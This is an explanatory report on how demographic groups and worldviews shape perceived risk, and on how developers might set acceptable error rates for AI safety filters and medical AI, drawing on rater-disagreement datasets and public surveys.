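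People who often felt discriminated against rated all 19 hazards higher than other people did, but the gap varied by hazard. It was largest for hazards such as nuclear waste, chemical manufacturing and lead, and small for cars, multiple sexual partners and most natural disasters. A general tendency to worry would have raised all the ratings by similar amounts, so the uneven pattern fits better with distrust of the companies and officials who impose risks on others.

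Power explains the gender gap less convincingly. In the survey, about three-quarters of nonwhite men and women agreed that minority communities lack the political clout to keep hazardous facilities away, compared with 56% of both white men and white women. White women saw more danger than white men but held similar views about who has power. However, a question about women's own influence, rather than that of minority communities, might have produced a different result.

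Trust and control are also separate. According to Satterfield and colleagues, *Gender, race, and perceived risk* found that white men had only qualified trust in the institutions that manage risks and preferred to manage risks themselves. For an AI product, this suggests asking people whether they could appeal against a decision or opt out, as well as whether they trust the company.

People may also object to a technology because it seems unfair. For example, someone can believe a hiring system is accurate and still object to who gains from it. The University of Oxford describes a survey across ten advanced economies in which men and women differed over how fair it is to introduce automation and AI at work.

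### Worldview and identity-protective cognition

In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), Dan Kahan and his co-authors reject two other common explanations for the gender gap. They argue that a difference in scientific knowledge cannot be the cause, because the gap exists even among scientists who specialise in risk assessment. They also argue that women's role as carers cannot explain it, because Black men's risk ratings are close to women's.

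Kahan and his co-authors base their own explanation on work by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who sorted worldviews along two dimensions. The first runs from hierarchical people, who think roles and resources should depend on things like sex, rank or family, to egalitarians. The second runs from individualists, who expect people to fend for themselves, to solidarists, who expect them to depend on one another. Kahan and his co-authors measured both with 32 statements. Agreeing that "the women's rights movement has gone too far" raises a person's hierarchy score, and agreeing that the government interferes far too much in everyday life raises their individualism score.

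Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that worldviews affect how people judge risk through identity-protective cognition, the tendency to believe or dismiss claims of danger in whatever way protects one's standing in a group. Suppose a man's status among his friends and colleagues comes from running a factory. Evidence that factories harm people would justify restricting his work and might lower others' opinion of him. He therefore has a motive to find fault with the evidence, and so do people who admire men like him. The same motive could make him quick to believe that something is dangerous if it threatens his way of life.

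The 2005 draft, which the 2007 article substantially revised, reports a 2004 telephone survey of 1,844 Americans about nuclear power, global warming and pollution. The table below gives each group's average concern, with higher scores meaning more concern. The researchers split the sample at the median on each scale, so "hierarchical" means only more hierarchical than the middle respondent.

| Group | Hierarchical individualist | Hierarchical solidarist | Egalitarian individualist | Egalitarian solidarist |
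|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

Among white men, worldview made a difference of 0.62 points, more than twice the largest gap between white men and white women who shared a worldview. Hierarchical individualists made up 49% of white men, 31% of white women, 8% of Black men and 11% of Black women. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan attributes the white male effect to hierarchical individualist white men, who make up less than a sixth of the US population, and reports the same pattern for climate change in 2013 data. This is a better case for a distinct group than the 1994 procedure of removing the lowest scorers, because it identifies the men by worldview and not by the hazard ratings that need explaining.

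The best evidence for identity protection is that the same people are relaxed about some risks and alarmed by others, a pattern that general risk aversion could not produce. Hierarchical respondents were the least concerned about the environment and guns but the most concerned that abortion endangers women's health. Among white respondents, hierarchical women were more concerned about abortion than hierarchical men. Kahan and his co-authors had predicted this, reasoning that abortion rights threaten the status of women whose standing comes from motherhood.

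However, the survey does not show that worldview accounts for all of the gender gap. When the researchers added worldview to a regression on environmental risk, the coefficient for being female fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. It disappeared when they instead added a separate term for hierarchical white men. But that regression compares all women with the remaining men, who are mostly egalitarian, and hierarchical women lower the women's average. In the table, egalitarian individualist white women still score significantly higher, by 0.18, than the men who share their worldview. Egalitarianism appears to narrow the gap between white men and women without always closing it.

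The results for race are even less clear. The coefficient for being Black was small (0.05) and became statistically insignificant once the regression included worldview. Yet Black hierarchical individualists were far more concerned about the environment than white ones, and Black respondents' ratings hardly varied with worldview. Worldview seems to predict white Americans' judgments of these risks much better than Black Americans'. That conclusion is tentative, because the survey included only about 40 Black hierarchical individualists.

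The hierarchy scale also has a flaw as an explanation of racial differences. It treats agreement that discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem as an egalitarian answer, but a Black respondent may agree because of personal experience. Satterfield and colleagues counted a very similar answer, "I often feel discriminated against", as a sign of vulnerability. If the two surveys partly measure the same experience under different names, we cannot tell from their results whether vulnerability or worldview matters more. Anyone deciding whether a worldview-driven judgment deserves weight might therefore dismiss a report of harm as ideology.

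### Worldview scales outside the United States

American researchers developed most of these scales, which work less well outside the United States. Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, built a British version with nine statements on hierarchy and six on individualism. In a nationally representative survey of 1,533 people, this version broadly predicted risk perceptions in the expected directions.

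Lord also tried to test whether worldviews cause risk perceptions, which surveys taken at a single time cannot establish. In an experiment with 594 people, one group read material designed to make them more egalitarian, after a reminder of their own mortality meant to strengthen the effect. Their worldview scores did not differ from the other group's, and neither did their risk perceptions, so the experiment left the causal claim untested. A fair test would have to change people's worldviews, which may be too stable to change in one sitting.

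Worldview is harder to measure outside the West. Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, gave a 12-statement measure to 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. It comes from the same theory as Kahan's measure but adds a fourth worldview, fatalism. In Seoul, answers to the three statements about hierarchy were too inconsistent to add up to a meaningful score. The measure also predicted environmental concern less well there than in Arkansas. The Arkansas survey took place more than three years before the Seoul one, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a company that used the measure to explain why its Korean and American users differ in caution could mistake the questionnaire's poor fit in Korea for a difference in worldview.

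### Politics and AI

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that, after adjustment for demographic differences, people who were one standard deviation more conservative saw more risk in AI for medical diagnosis (by 0.14 standard deviations) and in driverless cars (by 0.22). For AI in general the difference was 0.08, too small to be statistically significant. Men saw less risk than women in all three cases, which matches the familiar gender gap. The political pattern differs from that in the older surveys, where the white men who saw little risk were more conservative than average.

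Identity-protective cognition can lead conservatives to take some risks seriously. Kahan expected hierarchical individualists to be sensitive to activities that threaten their identities, and a self-driving car might threaten someone who values self-reliance. But the theory could equally predict that they would defend AI as a product of private enterprise. Because it fits either result, neither would support it much. To test it properly on AI, researchers would have to specify in advance whose status a particular system supports or threatens, as Kahan and his co-authors did for guns and abortion.

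Political differences over AI are also unstable. By June 2025, Pew's surveys showed almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats in concern about AI, but Democrats were the more pessimistic party in the February 2026 survey. The survey questions differ from one another and from those in the 2021 research, so the results don't show a single trend. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that today's cautious users are liberal or conservative, or that a system's critics and defenders will divide as people did over nuclear power. A party average can also hide disagreements within each party, such as between conservatives who dislike regulation and those who dislike rapid social change.

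### Telling the causes apart

To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure all the proposed factors in the same people. Borwein and colleagues measured risk aversion and rough stand-ins for exposure, Satterfield and colleagues measured felt vulnerability, and Kahan and colleagues measured worldview. When a survey leaves out one factor, another can look more important than it is. The table lists the data an organisation could collect about its own system and the results that would point to each cause.

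| Cause | What to measure | Results that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| General risk aversion | Several lottery choices with different guaranteed sums, and a choice between a safe AI system and a riskier one with the same average outcome | People who avoid gambles with money also choose the safer system, whatever the type of harm. The group gap shrinks among equally averse people. |
| Exposure | Records of how often people in each group encounter the system's errors, and how serious those errors are | Concern is highest where recorded errors are most frequent or serious. The gap shrinks among equally exposed people. |
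| Susceptibility | Health, savings and available alternatives, recorded separately from how vulnerable people feel | Among equally exposed people, those whom an error would hurt most accept the least risk. |
| Trust and power | Trust in the particular operator, and whether people can appeal, opt out or influence its rules | The gap is wide for risks that others impose and narrow for risks people control. Offering a real right of appeal reduces it. |
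| Worldview | A scale tested in the same country, without questions about the system or about personal experience of discrimination | The same people dismiss some risks and exaggerate others, in directions that researchers predicted beforehand. The pattern persists among people with similar exposure. |

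## Measuring tolerance for particular AI errors

Two kinds of study come closer to measuring how many mistakes people would accept from AI than questions about how worried they are about it and why. In one, people rate an AI system's actual outputs, which shows what each of them would count as a missed harm. In the other, researchers ask people for the highest error rate or risk they would accept. Setting a limit requires both, because a rule such as "miss no more than 5% of harmful images" means little until someone has decided which images are harmful.

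The racial group most negative about AI in general may not be the one that sees the most harm in particular outputs. In Pew's February 2026 survey, white adults were the most negative racial group about AI's effect on society. But in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), people in the United States and Britain rated particular AI-generated images, and white raters saw the least harm in them and Black raters the most.

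### Rating AI-generated images

Rastogi and colleagues' dataset, DIVE, follows earlier work on text. They cite a 2021 paper by Kumar and colleagues on toxic comments as evidence that raters' demographic groups can help predict their judgments. In DICES, a 2023 dataset of rated conversations with chatbots, disagreement between raters was treated as information about safety.

DIVE contains 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The possible problem is bias in 450 images, sexual content in 300 and violence in 250. The researchers divided raters into 30 groups by combining two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each combination through the online platform Prolific, and kept 637 after removing careless raters. Each person rated about 50 images, so each image received about 32 ratings.

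Raters said how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
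| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The gap between women and men falls from 0.23 to 0.09 when raters are asked what other people would think instead of what they think themselves, and the gap between Black and white raters falls from 0.43 to 0.20. Raters asked about others are predicting the public's reaction, and they can agree on that even when their own reactions differ. A company that asks only about others will therefore find less disagreement than one that asks raters for their own views. Age made almost no difference to either answer.

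All these averages are low. The images came from a contest in which people tried to make image generators produce something unsafe, and Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that trained reviewers had disagreed about, so groups would probably disagree less often about everyday output.

### The group association index

Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index to measure how much the members of a group agree with one another, which average scores don't show. The index is the agreement within a group divided by the agreement between its members and everyone else. Both are on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An index above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. For this analysis, the researchers used the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

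| Raters | All | Aged 44 and over | Aged 28–43 | Aged 18–27 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| White | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| East Asian | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Latinx | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| All | – | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

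The youngest Black raters score 1.38, well above the figure for Black raters as a whole (1.12) or young people as a whole (1.04), although age on its own looks unimportant here, as does gender. A panel balanced separately by age and by race could include very few of these raters. After adjustment for the number of comparisons, only the values for all Black raters and for the two younger Black groups remain statistically significant in the table.

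The index measures how cohesive a group is, not how strict it is. White raters score 1.06 even though they gave the lowest harm ratings. Members of a group with a high index can also disagree a great deal. Agreement among the youngest Black raters was 0.33, which is higher than the 0.24 between them and everyone else but low enough that two of them chosen at random would often have disagreed about an image.

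### What a five-person panel would flag

Safety teams rarely collect 32 ratings for each image. Rastogi and colleagues put the usual number at three to five, so they simulated panels of five. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from raters outside it, averaged each set, and checked whether only the group's average crossed the threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and kept the images for which this happened in at least half the runs.

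Of the 450 bias images, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the remaining raters passed. White raters passed 17 bias images that other raters flagged. In every category, women flagged more images than men did, including most of the images that men flagged.

Chance in drawing the panels is unlikely to explain these splits. If two groups judged an image alike, and a panel from either had a probability *p* of flagging it, the first group's panel would flag it and the second's would pass it with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. Chance in who was recruited is harder to rule out, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings for each image. The 100 draws of five therefore mostly reuse the same people, and one or two unusually strict raters could put an image on the list.

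Reviewers trained in safety policy had flagged 24% of the images by majority vote, but they and two automated classifiers missed many bias-related images that the wider pool considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic data on those reviewers, so they couldn't tell whether training or background explains the difference.

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether women see more harm in these images because so many of the sexual ones depict women. The test used the distance between a rater's two scores, which was smaller for women than for men. Removing the 350 sexual and gender-related images hardly changed the difference between women and men, which went from 0.155 to 0.140. This counts against the idea that women were reacting mainly to pictures of women, but it leaves the cause open. It also doesn't independently confirm DIVE, because the 637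 raters and the 1,000 images appear to be the same.

Wang and colleagues also read the raters' 5,372 comments and found that people often considered things outside the task. Some called an image disturbing because a face was distorted. Many raters marked the picture produced by the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" as violent because the paint looked like blood. A developer who treats every such rating as a missed harm may set a safety limit that partly reflects picture quality.

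Recruiting hundreds of raters is expensive, so a company might instead have a language model imitate each group. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small open model. Telling the model each rater's gender, age and ethnicity raised the correlation between its scores and people's from about 0.02 to 0.23, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Adding examples of real ratings did not improve it further. Larger models may do better, but members of a group disagree so much that even a perfect imitation of the group's average would match individual members only loosely.

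### How a majority label erases a minority

To test a filter, developers need to know which items are harmful, and they often settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. Suppose a group makes up a share *s* of the raters, its members flag an item with probability *a*, and everyone else flags it with probability *b*. The expected share of raters who flag the item is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*, and with many raters the item gets the label "harmful" only if this share is above one half. If the group is a fifth of the raters, and all its members flag the item but nobody else does, the share is 20% and the item isn't labeled harmful.

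Larger panels usually make labels more reliable, but here they make the minority's view less likely to determine the label. A randomly chosen panel of five would contain a majority from that group about 6% of the time, so the item would occasionally be labeled "harmful". With a panel of 25, that would happen about once in 2,700 tries.

The same loss can make a poor filter look good. The chatbot filter in the earlier example faced 1,000 harmful messages a day. Suppose 100 of them are insults that only one community recognises, and a majority vote labels them harmless. The test then contains 900 harmful messages. If the filter misses 45 of these, the developer reports a 5% miss rate. But the filter also lets through all 100 insults, and the test counts each one as a correct decision. By the community's own labels, the filter misses 145 of the 1,000 harmful messages, or 14.5%.

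Developers also use ratings to train models, and how they handle disagreement among raters can then matter more than which raters they choose. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. They report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The figure comes from a type of regression that estimates odds, so it probably means that men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, not that their scores were 18% lower. The toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by race, unlike the harm ratings in DIVE.

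Ali and colleagues then trained two versions of each of seven base models, one on women's ratings and one on an equal number of men's. Training on women's ratings made the models' answers less toxic than training on men's, by 0.035 on the study's toxicity score. In another experiment, they tested different ways of combining everyone's ratings. The figures below show how much each method reduced toxicity compared with no training.

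| How the researchers handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Took the first rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Used only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Switching from majority votes to the full set of ratings gained 0.084, more than twice the effect of switching from men's ratings to women's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Some of the gain may instead come from having more data. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer, and requiring unanimity discards most of the data because raters disagreed about 85% of the time. Still, averaging did much better than using only the first rater's rating, though both leave one rating per answer. Averaging may have helped by preserving minority views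 or by smoothing out individual mistakes.

The experiment also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score how toxic the trained models' answers were. Its scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but the results still depend on the standards of toxicity behind both.

Many tests discard severity as well as disagreement. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety tests and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scoring. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A pass-or-fail test can produce the same result for a group that finds an image mildly distasteful and a group that finds it deeply threatening.

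### Telling disagreement from carelessness

Raters who click at random and raters who sincerely hold unusual views both disagree with the majority. A company that removes raters for disagreeing too often will therefore remove some of the people it most needs to hear from. Better checks detect carelessness without comparing raters' answers to the majority's on disputed items.

Rastogi and colleagues included five plainly harmless images, such as a photograph of a dog, in each rater's set. A rater who called one of these harmful was probably not paying attention. Raters could pass all five checks by calling every image harmless, so the researchers also flagged people who chose "not harmful" very often. But this second check would also flag sincere raters with a high tolerance for offensive images. White raters and men gave lower harm scores on average, so removing everyone it flagged could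 have made the remaining pool look more cautious than the people it represents.

For this reason, reviewers checked flagged raters manually instead of removing them automatically. They looked at how long the person had spent on each image, whether their answers followed a mechanical pattern, and whether their comments explained unusual ratings. A good comment could keep a flagged rater from being removed.

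Random answers reduce agreement within a group, which is the numerator of the group association index, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the high values among younger Black raters. Low values are harder to interpret. For example, the score of 0.83 for East Asian raters aged 44 and over could reflect inattention or a wide range of opinions.

### Asking for a limit outright

Ratings show what people regard as an error, but not how many errors they would tolerate. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) measured this more directly among 933 Australians in 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.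 Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

These answers are much closer to risk tolerance than Pew's questions about concern, but none of them gives a usable limit. Someone who supports the ten-year delay prefers a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk, but might consider 0.5% either acceptable or outrageous. If everyone answered both questions, at least 74% of the sample supported a delay that leaves a 0.5% risk and also wanted AI to be as safe as flying, where the risk is far lower.

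The question about a 1% risk comes closest to measuring the maximum risk people would accept. For many people, the offer would be worth accepting on purely selfish grounds. If the catastrophe killed everyone at once, someone who expects to live another 40 years would be trading those years for a 99% chance of 60, or 59.4 years on average. Those who refused may have been thinking about their children and everyone else who would die, or they may not have believed in the benefits, and the question doesn't separate these reasons. It also offers a single figure, so someone who would accept a 0.9% risk gives the same answer as someone who would accept none.

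Noetel gives only national totals, so it doesn't show whether men and women, or people with more and less exposure to AI, would choose different limits. Even with a breakdown by group, a sample of 933 could reveal only fairly large differences. If the sample had equal numbers of men and women, a gap between them of less than about six percentage points could easily be sampling error.

### Error rates people accept from medical AI

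Medicine is a better setting for questions about limits, because the mistakes are specific and people already accept some from doctors. The newest of these studies, *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026), surveyed newsletter subscribers of a British charity for people with macular disease, which damages central vision. It asked who should read the eye scans used to decide whether a patient needs more treatment.

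Clinton and colleagues asked people to rank descriptions of 13 versions of the service. The versions differed in whether a human or an AI read the scan first, whether the error rate was 5%, 10% or 20%, how quickly the result came, and whether anyone checked it. From the rankings of the 181 people who finished, the researchers estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a version's appeal. The error rate and whether anyone checked the result mattered most, each accounting for 34% of the total importance. Whether a human or an AI read the scan first accounted for 11%.

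By these scores, the average respondent would prefer a service with a 20% error rate and a human checker (−0.03) to one with a 5% error rate and no checker (−0.79). The 20% rate subtracted 0.93 and the human checker added 0.90, while the 5% rate added 0.86 and having no checker subtracted 1.65. People may have assumed that the checker would catch most of the first reader's mistakes, or they may value a second look for its own sake. A hospital that asked people only for a maximum error rate would not learn how much a human checker matters to them.

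Age and gender did not predict how people felt about the 5% or the 20% error rate, though with 181 respondents the study could have missed a moderate gender difference. People with more education were more tolerant of errors, but this result needs confirming. The researchers tested five characteristics against 11 features, and 55 tests would produce about three "significant" results by chance. More than half of those who started the survey did not complete it, and several found the ranking too difficult. No version had an error rate below 5%, so the results show how patients ranked the rates offered but not the highest rate they would accept.

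In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked co-workers in the radiology department of a Copenhagen hospital what error rate they would accept from people reporting on arthritis of the knee, and then what rate they would accept from AI. The 44 answers they analysed averaged 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. The researchers collected no demographic information.

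Earlier research found that human readers disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of such scans, and the department's own algorithm had an error rate of 13%. Both exceed the average limit of 6.8% set for AI. That average is sensitive to individual answers. Lenskjold and colleagues left out one person who would have accepted a 30% error rate from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the average limit for AI to about 8.4%.

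Doctors often judge AI against other doctors. In the 2021 paper *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents wanted AI used for screening to outperform the average specialist, and 80% wanted the same of AI that helps a specialist make a diagnosis. About 21% of radiologists, radiation oncologists and dermatologists wanted a screening system to outperform the best specialist, compared with 10.5% of ophthalmologists. A hospital that consulted only its ophthalmologists would set a looser limit than one that consulted only its dermatologists, whatever the mix of men and women in either department.

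Patients can want a system to work equally well for everyone, which a single error rate does not measure. *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* (Carter, Carolan and colleagues, 2023) reports online discussions with 50 women of breast-screening age. The women expected very high performance, and they expected it to be equally high for everyone who is screened. A system that misses 3% of cancers in nine-tenths of patients and 13% in the rest has an overall miss rate of 4%. It could meet a 5% limit and still not meet these women's expectation of equal performance.

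### What counts as an error

An error rate is meaningful only if "error" is defined. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Under one review standard, 28% of the notes had at least one error. Under another, which required less proof to count something as an error, 97% of the same notes did. One company counts only major or critical omissions as defects in its published figure for how much information its product captures. A patient who would accept errors in 30% of notes might be happy with these products or appalled by them, depending on the definition, which a survey would probably never mention.

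Respondents may also define the same word differently. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), which reports an online survey, notes that people may take "accuracy" to mean factual correctness, sound reasoning, freedom from bias or relevance to the question. It adds that "work" covers both surgeons and people drafting internal emails. If women and men have different errors in mind when they answer, the survey may record a difference in tolerance that does not exist.

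An error rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. Yu and colleagues took the share of harmful requests that one chatbot failed to refuse and multiplied it by how common such requests are in real use. The chatbot complied with 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. Requests involving hate or toxicity are also more common, so for every 100,000 messages of all kinds, the chatbot would comply with about seven of them, compared with about one harmful request about self-harm. Someone asked to accept errors on "one in 20" harmful requests and someone asked to accept errors on "seven in 100,000" messages could be judging the same system.

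### Very small risks and missing costs

The choice of units matters even more for rare catastrophes. The yearly risk of one in 100,000 in the earlier aviation example equals one in 10 million per flight hour, or one in 2,000 over 50 years of flying. Few people intuitively grasp the difference between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, and the lifetime figure sounds far more alarming than the hourly one.

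The comparison with aviation in SARA has the same weakness. Noetel compares a risk of one death per 30 million flights with expert forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky. If a 2% risk is spread evenly over 75 years, it is about 8,000 times the yearly risk from flying for someone who takes one flight a year, but only 800 times the risk for someone who takes ten. AI is much riskier on either calculation, but "as safe as aviation" does not give engineers a specific number to design to.

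People also choose stricter limits when they see no downside. Respondents to the aviation question were not asked what they would give up for that level of safety. The question about a ten-year delay is more informative because it includes a tradeoff, but the delay means little to someone who has no idea what advanced AI would have provided in that time. A patient waiting for a new drug and a person who expects to lose a job to AI would judge the same delay very differently.

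### Asking more of machines than of people

The Danish radiology staff would accept fewer mistakes from AI than from one another. Women in Sweden interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were likewise much more willing to forgive a radiologist than AI for missing a breast cancer. They felt that it is human to make mistakes, but most expected technology in healthcare not to make them and saw little reason to introduce it if it did.

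Some of this may be habit or distrust. Lenskjold et al. suggest that human colleagues have earned goodwill that an algorithm lacks. Two of the Swedish women gave a better reason, which is that an AI's mistakes are systematic. A radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day affects a few patients, but a flaw in software can affect everyone it screens.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a woman has a slow-growing tumour that should be visible at two successive screenings, and every reader, human or AI, misses 5% of such tumours. If different radiologists read the two scans and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. If the same AI reads both scans, and the features that caused the first miss are still there, the chance is close to 1 in 20. The actual difference would be smaller, because radiologists tend to find the same tumours difficult.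 But two systems with identical error rates can still leave patients with very different chances of a late diagnosis.

For the same reason, an AI that checks its own work may catch none of its mistakes. The British eye patients valued an AI checker almost as highly as a human one (0.74 against 0.90). Their answer makes sense if the second system makes different mistakes from the first, but the survey did not specify whether it would.

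A double standard can also lead to more deaths. In an invented example, human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in one country, and self-driving cars would kill 800. If the public insists on halving the deaths before it accepts the cars, it accepts 200 avoidable deaths for every year it waits. People could still have good reasons to wait, since a software fault might affect every car at once, and the 800 might include more pedestrians, who gain less from the technology. But a survey question that is only about how safe a self-driving car should be gives respondents no reason to consider the deaths caused by waiting.

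### Asking about both errors at once

Many of these faults shrink if people choose between complete outcomes instead of naming a percentage. For the chatbot filter, a survey could describe what each of three settings would do in a day. The loose and strict settings below come from the earlier example, and the middle one is invented.

| Setting | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Extra blocks for each extra harmful message caught |
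|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 200 | 1,998 | – |
| Middle | 100 | 7,992 | 60 |
| Strict | 50 | 19,980 | 240 |

A respondent who picks the middle setting accepts 60 extra false alarms to catch one more harmful message but refuses 240. So *r*, the number of false alarms the person considers as bad as one missed harmful message, is between 60 and 240. Further choices between closer settings would narrow the range. Because *r* has the same meaning for everyone who has seen the same messages, researchers could compare it between men and women, or between people the filter often blocks and people it rarely does.

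Respondents would need to see examples of both kinds of message, including some that groups label differently, or they would again be judging different errors. Researchers could show half of the sample the settings in reverse order, and tell half that human moderators make the decisions. If people's choices changed with the order, the questionnaire would be partly responsible for the figure for *r*. If they became stricter when the moderator was a machine, researchers could ask whether they were concerned about systematic mistakes, concerned about having no one to appeal to, or simply disliked the technology.

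## Which differences should count

A survey of this kind could find that one group would accept 60 extra false alarms to catch one more harmful message, while another would accept 240. Whoever sets the limit must still decide whether to act on that difference. Legal scholars and psychologists have long argued about the broader question of whether regulators should follow public judgments of risk at all when experts disagree with them.

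### The case for leaving it to experts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that public fears are a poor guide to regulation. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) explains that this usually leads people to overestimate well-publicised dangers such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underestimate less striking ones such as heart disease. Feelings also influence these judgements, so people who hear only that an unfamiliar technology is risky tend to conclude that it has few benefits as well.

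Such mistakes can lead to more deaths when money is limited. Suppose a chatbot company can afford only one of two safety projects. One would prevent two deaths a year from a rare failure that newspapers have reported widely, and the other would prevent ten from bad advice about common medicines. If the company chooses the first because its users fear that failure more, eight more people die each year.

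Sunstein therefore wanted politically insulated experts to regulate risks by cost-benefit analysis. He supported the US system, in which a central office can reject health, safety and environmental rules on cost-benefit grounds. Stephen Breyer had earlier compared public perceptions of risk with experts' projections in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* cites both men for the worry that regulators who follow public opinion will swing between neglect and hysteria.

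Sunstein saw nothing undemocratic in this. He believed that governments should "respond to people's values, not to their blunders", and that people would disown their blunders if they thought harder.

Letting experts set a safety limit does not settle whose risk tolerance it reflects, because experts also differ in how they judge risks. Flynn and colleagues cite research in which female physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technologies than their male colleagues did, and the AI experts Pew surveyed also differed by gender in their views.

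### What a count of deaths leaves out

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on the 1994 survey, argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that danger is real but risk is socially constructed. People really are hurt, but someone has to decide how to measure the harm. Suppose a chatbot's rate of dangerous errors per message halves while the average user starts sending three times as many messages. Dangerous errors per user then rise by half, and the developer chooses which of the two accurate figures to publish.

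Flynn and colleagues summarise earlier findings that people's judgments of a risk also depend on whether they take it voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether its benefits go to those who bear it. For example, two AI systems might each be expected to kill one person a year, but one plans routes for mountaineers who know the danger, while the other dispatches ambulances to callers who have no alternative. Someone can accept the first and reject the second without having miscalculated the risk.

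Cost-benefit analysts can try to price such concerns by inferring the value of avoiding a risk from surveys, or from the extra wages people demand for dangerous work. Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that labour-market figures apply everywhere else, and point out that the biases Sunstein wants to exclude can affect these valuations too. Surveys also attract "protest" answers from people who offer nothing, name an implausibly large sum or refuse to name one, often because they reject the idea of pricing a public good. Analysts usually discard these answers, which excludes the views of the people who object most.

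Still, an objection about consent does not make the objector's risk estimate accurate. The person who rejects the ambulance system may be right about consent and still misjudge the number of callers who die by a factor of a thousand.

### "Fear of Democracy" and Sunstein's answer

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that many of the fears Sunstein considered irrational express cultural values. If so, experts who override those fears also override people's ideas of a good society. Kahan later gave two examples. Some people oppose nuclear power partly because they think it wrong to leave toxic waste to future generations, and some oppose gun control because they consider it servile to rely entirely on the state for protection. Estimating the chance that future generations will find a solution for the waste, or the number of lives gun control would save, does not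 address these objections.

Kahan also describes an experiment on nanotechnology. About 80% of the participants had heard little or nothing about it, but almost 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings predicted those opinions more strongly among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and also among those the researchers gave information. If people used feelings as a substitute for information, feelings should have mattered less to both groups. Kahan did not consider this conclusive. Even a conclusive result would show only that feelings do more than fill gaps in knowledge. It would not show that a regulator should follow them.

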